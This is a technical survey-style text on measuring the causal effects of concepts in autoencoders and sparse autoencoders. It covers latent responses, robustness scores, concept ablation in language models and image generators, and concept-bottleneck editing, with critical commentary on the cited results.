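Fixing an entry does not guarantee that the decoder leaves the corresponding part of the picture alone. A decoder that has only ever drawn shadows in the right place might move the shadow with the pendulum, whatever the shadow's entry says. Leeb and colleagues' method, latent responses, detects such side effects by using the encoder as a measuring instrument:

1. Take a code $c$ and replace one entry $c_j$ with a value $\tilde c_j$ drawn at random from that entry's usual distribution.
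2. Decode the changed code into a picture.
3. Encode that picture.
4. Decode and re-encode the original code in the same way, and compare the two results.

If we write $h(c) = E(D(c))$ for decoding and encoding again, the response of entry $k$ to a change in entry $j$ is

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{c,\ \tilde c_j}\ \big|\,h_k(c^{\,j \leftarrow \tilde c_j}) - h_k(c)\,\big|^2$$

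When $j = k$, the response measures how much of the intervention remains after decoding and re-encoding. The response is near 0 if the encoder cannot detect the change in the picture and near 1 if the encoder recovers the new value almost exactly. (The squared difference between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2, and the factor of one half scales this to 1.) When $j \neq k$, the response measures how much changing one entry changes the encoder's estimate of another.

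The round trip also removes noise. During training, the decoder must reconstruct the same image from many slightly different codes, so it becomes insensitive to small changes in the code. A change survives the round trip only if the decoder renders it in the image and the encoder detects it there.

Leeb and colleagues applied this to a β-VAE trained on 3DShapes, whose code has 24 entries. Changing entry 20 altered the encoder's reading of entry 4, but changing entry 4 did not alter its reading of entry 20. The effect arises because changing entry 20 changes the decoded image in a way that affects the value the encoder computes for entry 4. Inside the code, the entries are separate numbers with no causal link between them.

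This result helped correct the label of entry 4. The table behind DCI disentanglement, a standard score of how nearly each entry predicts only one known property of the image, had linked entry 4 to the object's size. To check this, Leeb and colleagues drew replacement values from images that differed in only one known property and repeated the measurement. They found that entry 20 mainly controlled size, while entry 4 affected shape. Entry 4 had been correlated with size only because entry 20 influenced it.

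The same table showed that entries 16 and 22 together controlled the floor colour. Their codes formed ten clusters, one for each floor colour. Traversing either entry alone would cross only some of the clusters, so a viewer could wrongly conclude that the entry switches between two or three particular colours.

Leeb and colleagues summarised the second table in a causal disentanglement score. If $M^*_{fj}$ is the response of entry $j$ when the replacement values carry information only about property $f$, the score is

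$$\text{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_f M^*_{fj}}{\sum_{f,j} M^*_{fj}}$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is highest when each entry affects one property only. With 24 entries, it rose from 0.52 to 0.78 as the factor on the training penalty went from 1 to 8.

The main weakness of latent responses is that they depend on the encoder. If the encoder's output stays the same when the image visibly changes, the method records no change. If the decoder produces an image unlike any in the training data, the encoder may encode it incorrectly. The method also examines one entry at a time, so it works best when each concept corresponds to a single entry. Leeb and colleagues tested it mainly on synthetic or simple images.

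### Changing the image instead of the code

Suter and colleagues intervene at the other end. They change a known property of the image, such as an object's position, and check whether an entry that should represent something else stays the same. Suppose entry $l$ should capture property $i$, such as size. Let $g_i$ be a value of that property and $g_J$ a set of values for all the other properties. The shift that the others cause is

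$$s(g_i, g_J) = \big|\ \mathbb{E}[c_l \mid do(g_i)] - \mathbb{E}[c_l \mid do(g_i, g_J)]\ \big|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The interventional robustness score takes the worst shift for each size, averages over sizes, and compares the result with the furthest the entry ever gets from its overall average:

$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{g_i}\ \max_{g_J}\ s(g_i, g_J)}{\max_{g}\ \big|\,\mathbb{E}[c_l] - \mathbb{E}[c_l \mid do(g)]\,\big|}$$

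Here $g$ sets every property at once. For example, if moving or rotating an object can shift its "size" entry by at most 0.3, and the entry differs from its average by at most 1.5 overall, the score is $1 - 0.3/1.5 = 0.8$. A score of 1 means the other properties have no effect on the entry.

The worst case can expose problems that averages hide. Suter and colleagues tested five kinds of variational autoencoder on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, size, orientation and position. One entry followed size almost linearly on average, and it ranked in the top 18% and the top 33% of all entries on two standard scores based on association. But its robustness was in the bottom 4%, because changing the object's position or orientation could shift the entry's value considerably.

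A robust entry is not necessarily useful. The most robust of the five models, with a score of 0.72, retained the least information about the properties. The score is also computed without the decoder, so it doesn't measure how an entry affects the picture. Finally, it assumes that no property causes another, which is false for the pendulum pictures, where changing the pendulum's angle while keeping the light fixed changes the shadow.

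### Measuring the size and spread of the change

Roy and colleagues compared six kinds of autoencoder on five image datasets, training each combination three times for a total of 90 models. Their framework intervenes on the input image, on the code and on individual neurons, and also estimates how much of an input's effect passes through each layer of the encoder. Two of its measures summarise the difference image. Causal effect strength is the average squared size of the change:

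$$\text{CES}(k) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \lVert D(c) - D(c^{k \leftarrow b}) \rVert^2$$

The other, which they call intervention specificity, is the reciprocal of an entropy, so it is high when a few pixels account for most of the change and low when the change spreads over the whole picture. It measures how concentrated the change is in space, not whether the intervention changed only its intended concept. An entry that recolours only the wall would score poorly, even if wall colour were the intended concept, because walls are large. A third measure, circuit modularity, uses changes to known properties of the input and is high when different properties affect different neurons.

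The main finding is a trade-off between how strong the concepts are and how well the model separates them. The table compares the standard variational autoencoder with the β-VAE on 3DShapes and on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes.

| Dataset | Model | Average CES | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Standard | 8.2 | 0.10 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 5.0 | 0.31 |
| 3DShapes | Standard | 22.8 | 0.67 |
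| 3DShapes | β-VAE | 18.8 | 0.81 |

Roy and colleagues attribute this to the stronger penalty, which suppresses some entries and makes the rest specialise. Across the five models with continuous codes, the correlation between strength and separation was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. They found no significant correlation on CelebA or on a set of photographs of toys, so the evidence does not support their statement that the trade-off held in every dataset.

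The penalty can also suppress too much. On a dataset with seven properties, the β-VAE used only eight of its ten entries and, by another measure, separated the properties less well than the standard model.

Causal effect strength does not measure importance. Roy and colleagues point out that moving a large object and slightly changing the colour of the whole picture can give similar values. Closing a person's eyes changes few pixels but matters a good deal to anyone looking at the face.

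### Codes that snap back

The same experiments included a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE) with a list of 512 code vectors. Before decoding, it replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest one on the list, so a small intervention can disappear before it reaches the decoder.

For example, suppose the stored values along one dimension are 0 and 1. If we move a code from 0 to 0.4, the nearest stored value is still 0, so the decoder produces the same image. If we move it to 0.6, the nearest stored value becomes 1. A traversal would show no change and then a sudden one, and we couldn't infer the size of the effect from the size of the step.

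On dSprites, the VQ-VAE's average causal effect strength was only 0.17, and one of the ten dimensions tested had a measurable effect. The code still mattered, since the model reconstructed images better than any of the others. Roy and colleagues describe its effect strength as near zero on every dataset, but they measured 9.4 on 3DShapes, where all ten dimensions had an effect. Snapping the changed code back to the codebook evidently hides much more of the effect on some datasets than on others.

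It also distorts intervention specificity. When almost no pixels change, the entropy falls close to zero and its reciprocal becomes very large. The VQ-VAE's specificity exceeded 200,000 on dSprites, compared with about 0.19 for the continuous models. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping one stored vector for another instead of moving codes by small amounts, but they did not test this.

### Using decoded pictures to explain a classifier

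Binary codes avoid the problem because each value can only be flipped. In *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*, Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2021) used such a code to find out what image classifiers trained on CelebA had learned. Their autoencoder compresses the activations of a layer near the classifier's output, and a separate network learns to reconstruct the original photograph from the decoded activations. After an intervention on the code, the changed activations go to both the rest of the classifier, which gives a new prediction, and the image network, which produces a picture.

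Flipping the code reversed the prediction for 98.9% of images in a classifier for smiling, 97.1% in one for attractiveness and 92.1% in one for big lips. Gat and colleagues describe a single flip in one passage and flipping the discrete representation in another, so these figures may not measure the effect of one concept. Reconstruction alone changed about 2% of predictions for smiling and about 10% for big lips.

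The smiling flip also changed the person's apparent gender in the pictures. The attractiveness flip made attractive people look older, and the big-lips flip changed the person's skin colour. Gat and colleagues took these changes as signs of what each classifier relies on.

Another possible explanation is that the drawing network adds details the classifier does not use. The layer keeps little beyond what the classifier needs, so the drawing network has to fill in the rest. It drew a similar young woman for each of three people who differed in age, skin colour and sex. Women smile more often than men in CelebA, and a drawing network that learned only this correlation would draw a woman whenever the activations indicated a smile, even if the classifier did not use gender at all.

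Gat and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a training term that encourages the drawing network to be sensitive to the same activations as the classifier. For smiling, the similarity between the two sensitivities rose from 0.43 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. This ties the picture to activations that the classifier uses, but the drawing network can still draw a woman's face from an activation that means "smile".

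They also trained two smile classifiers on data with opposite biases: smiling was correlated with being a woman in one dataset and with being a man in the other. The gender of the smiling faces in the pictures switched accordingly. This shows that the method can reveal a bias in the data, but an image-generating network trained on the same biased photographs could produce the same result by itself.

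In a further check that bypassed the drawing network, Gat and colleagues used a text-guided image editor to change the gender of people in real photographs and ran the classifier on the results. For one unsmiling face, the smile score rose from 0.05 to 0.58. This is more direct evidence that the classifier responds to gender, as long as the editor did not also add a slight smile.

### Concepts with an on-off switch

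Tran and colleagues also wanted to explain a classifier, but their autoencoder works on images, and the classifier receives the decoded pictures. Each concept in the code is the product of a switch, which is 0 or 1, and an amount:

$$c_i = \gamma_i\, \alpha_i$$

For a handwritten letter, $\gamma_i$ might determine whether there is a middle stroke and $\alpha_i$ how long it is. Because $\alpha_i$ is always at least 0.5, a concept that is on never has a value of zero. Zero therefore clearly means that the concept is off, which it does not in an ordinary variational autoencoder. Other entries capture variations such as slant that should not affect the classifier.

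Training rewards switches that carry information about the classifier's answer. Trained on the letters A to F with three concepts, the autoencoder learned a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. Tran and colleagues could use these to explain why the classifier called a letter E: it would have answered F without the bottom stroke, C without the middle stroke, and B with a right stroke. They show the reconstruction before and after flipping a switch, along with the difference image, which isolates the stroke.

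To check whether a switch works consistently, they also counted how often flipping it turns each class into each other class. In symbols, the proportion of images in class $u$ that move to class $v$ when the switch is set to $d$ is

$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{\#\{x \text{ in class } u : f(D(c^{\gamma_i \leftarrow d})) = v\}}{\#\{x \text{ in class } u\}}$$

where $f$ is the classifier. A switch that turns E into F almost every time is easier to interpret than one that turns it into several different letters.

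A concept could have a large effect on the classifier without being understandable. On handwritten digits, one switch replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which changed the prediction without showing what distinguishes the digits. Tran and colleagues therefore penalised switches that alter many pixels, or that add ink in some places and remove it in others. The autoencoder then learned a concept for the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

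The difference images are neat partly because of this penalty. They show that the classifier responds to these strokes, but a classifier that relied on a letter's overall outline could respond in the same way. Tran and colleagues also warn that on-off concepts may not suit continuous properties such as colour or length.

### Editing sparse concepts inside an image generator

Researchers can also train an SAE on an image generator, whose later layers turn the edited activations into a picture. In a recent example, Kumar and colleagues' BLOCK removes objects and styles with a transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE. Other researchers add a bottleneck of named concepts to a generator, so they know in advance what an edit should change.

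These pictures show a downstream effect, and they are harder to compare than the outputs of a variational autoencoder. Generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and refine it in many steps, so two images from the same prompt can differ completely even without an edit. Using the same starting noise for both removes this source of variation. Even then, the edit can affect every step, and each step builds on the last. Removing a dog from a park might also move the trees, and a difference image would then show changes across most of the picture.

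For this reason, checking many images for particular concepts, as Kumar and colleagues did with their automatic classifier, is more informative than subtracting pixels.

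## Reading a concept from the change in a network's output

An image generator turns changed activations into a picture, but most networks produce a list of scores, one for each class or possible next token. An experimenter can deactivate a concept at one layer and run the later layers on the result. The downstream effect is the difference between the new scores and the scores from a run that keeps the concept.

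### Measuring the effect

The scores, or logits, can be any number. The network converts the logits $\ell_t$ into probabilities with

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

Experimenters usually report one of three changes. In the table, $\ell'$ and $p'$ are the values after deactivation.

| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a class or token | $p'_t - p_t$ | Changes that occur while the network is almost certain |
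| Logit of a class or token | $\ell'_t - \ell_t$ | Whether the competing logits changed as well |
| KL divergence | $\sum_t p_t \ln (p_t / p'_t)$ | Which tokens changed, and in which direction |

For example, suppose a classifier chooses between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the "no pedestrian" logit is 0. If deactivating a concept lowers the "pedestrian" logit from 10 to 6, the probability of a pedestrian falls only from 99.995% to 99.8%. The same drop of 4 in the logit, from 2 to −2, lowers the probability from 88% to 12%. If both logits fall by 4, the probabilities do not change.

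KL divergence covers every token, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but the result depends on the baseline. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures how far the reconstruction's output is from the original network's output, with and without the concept, and subtracts one distance from the other. This accounts for reconstruction error, but it can hide an effect. Suppose the original network gives two tokens 50% each, the unchanged reconstruction gives them 60% and 40%, and deactivating the concept reverses this to 40% and 60%. Both outputs are equally far from the original, so the measured effect is zero. Comparing the two reconstructions' outputs directly would reveal the change.

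A concept that changes the activations a lot does not necessarily change the output a lot, because the later layers are more sensitive in some directions than in others. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and the matrix $G$ records this sensitivity, then for small changes

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} G\, \delta$$

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this formula by zeroing SAE concepts 303 times at one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model. The formula ranked the effects almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997). The concept's value alone ranked them well, but less accurately (0.896).

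### An early experiment on image classifiers

Harradon and colleagues described most of this method in 2018, using autoencoders at several depths of an image classifier. The layers they encoded preserve the layout of the picture, so each concept in the code is a small image showing where the concept appears. They call these "coded feature images", though "concept images" is a simpler name.

They argued that no single neuron corresponds to something like a head, and they also gave a more general reason for changing codes instead of neurons. Suppose we insert a layer that turns two activations $(a, b)$ into $(a + b,\ a - b)$, and another that reverses this. The classifier's output stays the same, but the neurons between the two layers respond to different things. Individual neurons are therefore only one of many ways to divide up the same information, and we can choose one that people can interpret.

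To find one, they trained each autoencoder with three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1\, \lvert D(E(a)) - a \rvert_1 + \lambda_2\, \text{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(D(E(a)))\big) + \lambda_3\, L_{\text{interpretability}}$$

Here $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $r$ for the rest of the classifier. The shallow loss comes first and penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The deep loss penalises changes in the classifier's final output. The interpretability loss favours concept images that are mostly empty, smooth and independent of one another.

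Harradon and colleagues gave the deep loss much more weight than the shallow one. The decoder could then reconstruct the activations with small errors as long as the classification stayed the same, which left more freedom to find an interpretable code. However, the deep loss only helps preserve the network's output when the code is unchanged, and training never tests the decoder on codes with a concept removed.

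The experiment itself had four steps:

1. Run many images through the classifier with all the autoencoders in place, and set each concept image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
2. Average each concept image into a single number and record it as high or low.
3. Fit a Bayesian network, which is a set of tables giving the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of its causes. The causes of each concept are the concepts at the previous depth, and the last concepts determine the prediction.
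4. Use the fitted network to calculate how much each concept affects the prediction.

Concepts are switched off at random, so images with a missing concept do not otherwise differ systematically from the rest. Any consistent difference in the later concepts or the prediction must come from the intervention.

Harradon and colleagues ranked the concepts by expected causal effect. If $y$ is the prediction, $Z$ is everything observed about a case, and $Z_k$ is the part of $Z$ that concept $k$ does not influence, then

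$$\text{ECE}_k = \sum_v P(c_k = v \mid Z)\,\big[\,P(y \mid do(c_k = v), Z_k) - P(y \mid Z_k)\,\big]$$

The bracket compares forcing the concept to a value with not intervening. The sum weights each value by how likely it was in that case.

Suppose a concept is high in 60% of images and has no common cause with the classifier's prediction. The classifier predicts a pedestrian 90% of the time when the concept is forced high and 40% of the time when it is forced low. Without intervention, it predicts a pedestrian in $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 70\%$ of images, so forcing the concept high has an effect of +0.2 and forcing it low has an effect of −0.3. The concept is high in 77% of the images where the classifier predicts a pedestrian, so the expected causal effect is $0.77 \times 0.2 - 0.23 \times 0.3$, or about 0.09.

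This is much smaller than the 0.3 drop in probability from forcing the concept low. Across all images, with no evidence about the prediction, the positive and negative effects cancel exactly. We can use expected causal effects to rank concepts, but not to determine how far the prediction would fall if someone deleted the concept.

The main results came from a classifier trained on the Inria photographs of pedestrians. The top concept had an expected causal effect of 0.175. A concept that matched a person's outline came second with 0.097, and one that matched feet came last of the 14 listed with 0.0007. Harradon and colleagues labelled these concepts by looking at the photographs with the most similar concept images, but they did not say what the top concept depicts.

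They suggested that whether feet are visible may not matter much to the classifier. But the classifier might use feet and still get the same information from other concepts, such as one for legs, when the feet concept is missing.

When concepts from different depths are ranked together, a high rank may also partly reflect closeness to the output. The strongest concept in each autoencoder scored 0.175, 0.097, 0.057, 0.028 and 0.017, from deepest to shallowest. The comparison between outlines and feet avoids this problem because both concepts came from the same depth.

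A year later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019; not the team that built CausalVAE) reused the three losses and the expected causal effect in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They intervened on a bird classifier at a position where the earlier work had found a significant effect, and measured an expected causal effect of 0.0076. In a chest X-ray classifier, the largest of the five effects they reported was 0.014. They took the bird result as validation of the method, but they did not report the effect of switching off an arbitrary concept, so it's hard to tell whether 0.0076 is large.

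### Sparse concepts in language models

SAEs made it possible to run the same experiment on tens of thousands of concepts in one layer of a language model. They also made the result easier to predict, because comparing a concept's decoder direction with the model's output weights shows which tokens the concept should promote.

Liu and Deng tested such predictions with a matched comparison. In each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 concepts whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens. They zeroed each concept on the text that activates it most and measured the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. They paired each concept with another that promotes no coherent group but is active at the same position and has a decoder direction of matching size. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the first kind, depending on the layer, and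 between 0.02 and 0.13 for the second. Effects on ordinary text are probably smaller, since these texts were chosen for strong activation.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied concepts that respond to just one word and its variants, so their labels are hardly in doubt. They zeroed these concepts at every depth of several models, testing 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of these, the logit of the concept's own token fell significantly. Removing a concept in an early layer mostly disrupted the layers after it, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly.

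The average effects were often small. The logit fell by an average of 0.52 for concepts that respond to numbers, but by only 0.06 for common nouns, the largest group. Only 13% of the common-noun concepts changed the logit by more than 0.1. The test is also partly circular in the late layers. Cho and colleagues selected concepts whose decoder directions resemble the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Gemma-2 uses the same vectors to compute its output logits, so removing such a concept just before the output should lower that token's logit almost automatically.

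Some concepts affect where the model gets information rather than favouring particular tokens. In a language model, each token collects information from earlier tokens through attention. The collecting token produces a query, the earlier tokens produce keys, and the model takes more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to find concepts that should focus a query on a few keys. Removing one of these concepts changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched concept did (medians for different layers and models). For concepts that should make a key match many queries, the ratio was 9 to 37. An experimenter who looked only for tokens that a concept favours could easily dismiss these concepts as meaningless.

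Attention also lets a concept at an earlier position in the text affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect of zeroing a concept with the change implied by a score that uses only its value at the last token. The score often implied almost no change where zeroing had a clear effect, nearly always because the concept was never active at the last token.

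### The same concept in different contexts

Deactivating a concept once measures its effect in only one text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* repeated the deactivation in up to 64 contexts per concept to test whether the effect stays the same. The experiments used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 concepts, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The researchers compared two groups of concepts. "Value-like" concepts are tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" concepts support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. To find pointer-like concepts, they looked for concepts active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The tasks were copying from sequences of random words, assigning made-up labels, applying rules about invented categories, and translating single words.

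They first checked that the pointer-like concepts affect accuracy. For each task and SAE, they zeroed all the selected concepts at once on examples that the model had answered correctly. In all 12 cases, accuracy fell further than it did on average when they zeroed comparison sets of the same size, made up of similarly active concepts. In the labelling task, zeroing nine concepts in one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the comparison sets left it at 93.6% on average. The smallest effect was in the copying task, where zeroing five concepts in another SAE left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the comparison sets.

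The next step was to measure consistency. For each context $i$, the researchers recorded the change in the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary, $\Delta_i$, relative to the unchanged reconstruction. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if deactivating the concept always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes are unrelated. The researchers described a concept as having one output direction only if it scored at least 0.8. If it scored lower, they checked whether the changes followed another pattern: along one line but with either sign, in a few distinct directions, or within a small number of dimensions.

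Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like concepts with enough data had one output direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The four tasks and three SAEs gave 239 pointer-like selections, with some concepts selected for more than one task. Three of these selections had one output direction and three had effects in a few dimensions. The researchers classed 74 as diffuse, and the other 159 fitted none of their categories.

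A concept can play the same role across inputs even when removing it changes different logits. Suppose a concept helps the model copy a word, and the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "car". Removing the concept changes the two logits by $(-2, 0)$ when the word to copy is "apple" and by $(0, -2)$ when it is "car". The cosine similarity of these changes is 0, so the concept has no single output direction. But the logit of the correct word falls by 2 both times. Whether an effect is consistent therefore depends on how we describe the output, and a fixed list of tokens is a poor description for a concept that supports copying.

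This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not establish it for individual concepts. The researchers measured accuracy only after removing whole sets of concepts, so some concepts in a set may contribute nothing. Requiring a concept to be active on 90% of examples could also select for very general concepts, whose effects might vary for other reasons. All the results also come from one layer of one model.

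### The same concept with different output heads

The effect of a concept also depends on which part of the network uses it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* demonstrates this unusually cleanly in PolarBERT, a network that analyses data from IceCube, a detector made of light sensors buried in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and an output head, itself a small network, uses this summary to estimate the direction the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 concepts on the summaries. They then trained a second head to predict how large the direction error would be, without changing the rest of the network. Both heads therefore receive the same summary as their only input.

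One concept is active on bright, clean events, which have a lot of light and little of it from unreliable signals. The researchers also tested a group of 194 concepts whose activity falls as the share of unreliable signals rises, and a group of 135 whose activity rises with it. The table shows what happened when they set these concepts to zero.

| Concepts removed | Change in the error of the estimated direction | Change in the predicted log error |
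|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 concepts for clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 concepts for unreliable signals | −0.01° | −0.085 |

The direction head hardly used any of them. For comparison, removing unrelated concepts that were active equally often changed its error by 0.024° on average, and replacing the whole summary with its average moved the estimated direction by 56°. Giving unreliable events values typical of clean events made no difference either.

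The second head predicts the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees, so a change of 0.31 would turn a prediction of 10° into one of 14°. The signs in the table also make sense, because the head predicts a larger error without the evidence that an event is clean and a smaller one without the evidence of unreliable signals.

The researchers repeated the tests with three more SAEs trained from different random starting points. Each time, removing the corresponding bright-and-clean concept left the direction head unaffected and raised the predicted error, by 0.19 to 0.61. The result for the 194 concepts was slightly less stable. In one of the four SAEs, removing the corresponding group changed the direction output by about 10°, because the group included a concept that was important for reconstructing the summary.

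One concept did have a large effect on the direction head. Its average value rises with the brightness of events, although it is almost useless for telling whether an individual event is bright or dim. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0° for bright, clean events and by 10.9° for dim, clean ones. The researchers then multiplied its value by a range of factors. The resulting dose-response curve was V-shaped, with the smallest error at the concept's natural value and larger errors on either side. The second head's predicted error instead changed steadily in one direction as the factor increased.

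The researchers concluded that the direction head does not treat a higher value as "more brightness" and that the concept supports a well-formed summary when it has its natural value. That is plausible, but part of the V may come from the measure. If raising a concept's value always turned the estimated direction clockwise and lowering it always turned it anticlockwise, both changes would increase the error of an estimate that started out roughly correct. The error curve would then be V-shaped even though the estimate itself responded in a simple way. The curve shows that the head's accuracy depends on this value being about right. One would also have to plot the estimated direction to find out what the value does.

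To check whether their SAE had divided the summary in the wrong way for the direction head, the researchers also trained four more SAEs with an objective that preserves this head's output. Each contained 6 to 16 concepts whose removal changed the estimated direction, but none passed the tests for any of the listed physical properties.

### What an effect adds to a label

A concept's downstream effect shows whether a particular part of the network uses the concept and for what, which the label alone does not show. It can also test a label that implies a prediction about the output. In the neutrino model, the label "clean event" implied that removing the concept should raise the predicted error, and it did. A label such as "responds to feet" implies no clear prediction until someone specifies how detecting feet should affect the output.

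Activity by itself is a poor guide to this use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five language models answer questions directly and again after written reasoning. They used an SAE to find the concepts that were active at the answer in both runs, removed these from the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability. Removing them usually mattered, while removing equally many concepts that were active only in the direct run had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap between the runs barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54% had an above-average effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. (Average here means the median.)

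An experimenter can rank thousands of concepts by their effect on a network's output, measured by KL divergence, without learning what any of them represents. Even the concept with the largest effect in Harradon and colleagues' study remained unlabelled, as did the neutrino concepts that changed the estimated direction.

A small effect also doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. The neutrino researchers made a stronger case by removing whole groups of related concepts and repeating the test with other SAEs. The choice of SAE can matter a great deal. When Cho and colleagues removed single-word concepts using SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the token's rank among the model's predictions returned to within a factor of two of its original value in 96–98% of cases. With two other families of SAEs, the rank did not recover in this way. An experimenter who used only LlamaScope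 could have concluded that these concepts matter little to the model's predictions, when the result depended on how the SAE was trained.

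## Autoencoders trained so that a named concept can be switched or removed

An intervention can only test a concept that the code contains. An experimenter who wants to know how beards affect a classifier's output may find that an SAE has spread "beard" over several units, mixed it with something else or never learned it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, looked for six concepts in an SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model. The model answered questions about invented people, and each concept was a type of fact, such as a birth date or a university. For each type, the researchers compared how much the two most informative units revealed about it. The gap was zero for all six, so no unit stood out as the one to switch off.

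*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* looked for missing concepts in an SAE with 65,536 units, trained on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The SAE covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to its own training pictures. These figures may overstate how many concepts are missing, because an automatic labeller gave each unit only its best-matching name, so "couch" counts as missing if "sofa" is always a slightly better match.

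Researchers can avoid both problems by using labels to give chosen concepts their own places in the code. The autoencoder still has to reconstruct everything else, so these designs usually add an unlabelled part to the code.

### Swapping a concept inside an image generator

One way to build such a code into an image generator is to train the two together. The concept bottleneck generative model, an earlier method described in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), does this by inserting a layer of named concepts partway through the generator. It requires labelled photographs and a generator trained from scratch. The concept bottleneck autoencoder in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* instead fits inside a pretrained generator and leaves its weights unchanged.

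The first part of the generator turns random noise into an activation $w$. The encoder converts $w$ into scores for the named concepts plus 40 unlabelled numbers. The decoder rebuilds $w$ from these scores and numbers, and the rest of the generator turns the result into a picture. A yes-or-no concept such as smiling has two scores, one for and one against, and hair colour has a score for each colour. The training labels come from a classifier run on the generated pictures, or from CLIP, which needs only the concepts' names.

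Training the encoder to match the labels and the decoder to reconstruct $w$ is not enough, because the decoder would only ever receive codes that the encoder produced. The researchers therefore included interventions in the training. At each step, they choose a concept at random, swap its scores and decode the changed code. Two losses then apply:

- The classifier examines the new picture. It should find the new value of the chosen concept and the old values of all the other named concepts.
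- The encoder reads the rebuilt activation again. It should report the same values.

The 40 unlabelled numbers stay fixed during the swap. If they also encoded the smile, the decoder would receive conflicting information about it, so the losses penalize duplicating the named concepts in these numbers.

Suppose the scores for and against smiling are $(3, -1)$. Swapping them gives $(-1, 3)$, which stays within the usual range, and the user doesn't have to choose a strength. The swap edits the concept rather than deactivating it. The size of the edit depends on the encoder's confidence, so swapping $(0.2, 0.1)$ barely changes the code.

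To measure steerability for each target concept, the researchers took 5,000 activations whose pictures lacked the concept. They intervened and recorded the percentage of new pictures in which a separate classifier found the concept. The table gives these percentages for CelebA faces and for CUB, a set of bird photographs. A GAN is a generator that makes a picture in one pass.

| Generator | Earlier method | Swapped scores | Optimisation, full autoencoder | Optimisation, encoder only |
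|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, GAN | 25.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Faces, diffusion | 13.8 | 23.7 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
| Birds, GAN | 21.3 | 20.9 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| Birds, diffusion | 14.8 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 44.5 |

Swapping beat the earlier method in three of the four cases, but it failed more often than it worked. Success varied by concept. On the face GAN, swapping made the generated faces smile 64.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the earlier method. For "male", the earlier method did better, succeeding 53.7% of the time compared with 35.0% for swapping. The figures for the earlier method come from its own paper, because the researchers could not reproduce them with the released code.

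Training the autoencoder for the generator StyleGAN2 took 14 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 50 for the earlier method. For a diffusion model, it took 29.5 hours instead of 240. These savings assume that a trained generator already exists. Otherwise, the time needed to train one must be added to the autoencoder's training time.

Adding the two intervention losses helped more when CLIP supplied the labels, raising StyleGAN2's steerability from 6.5% to 20.6%. When the labels came from classifiers trained on labelled photographs, steerability rose only from 38.7% to 40.3%. Better labels therefore raised steerability more than the added losses did.

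### Searching for an edit instead of decoding one

The columns headed "optimisation" in the table come from a method that doesn't use the decoder. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the generator's activation that makes the encoder report the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{loss}\big(E(w + \delta),\ c^*\big) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \leq 0.1$$

The search takes 50 steps and restarts for each picture. It needs only an encoder, so the researchers also trained an encoder by itself, which they call a concept controller. Training took 6 hours for StyleGAN2 and 8.3 hours for the diffusion model.

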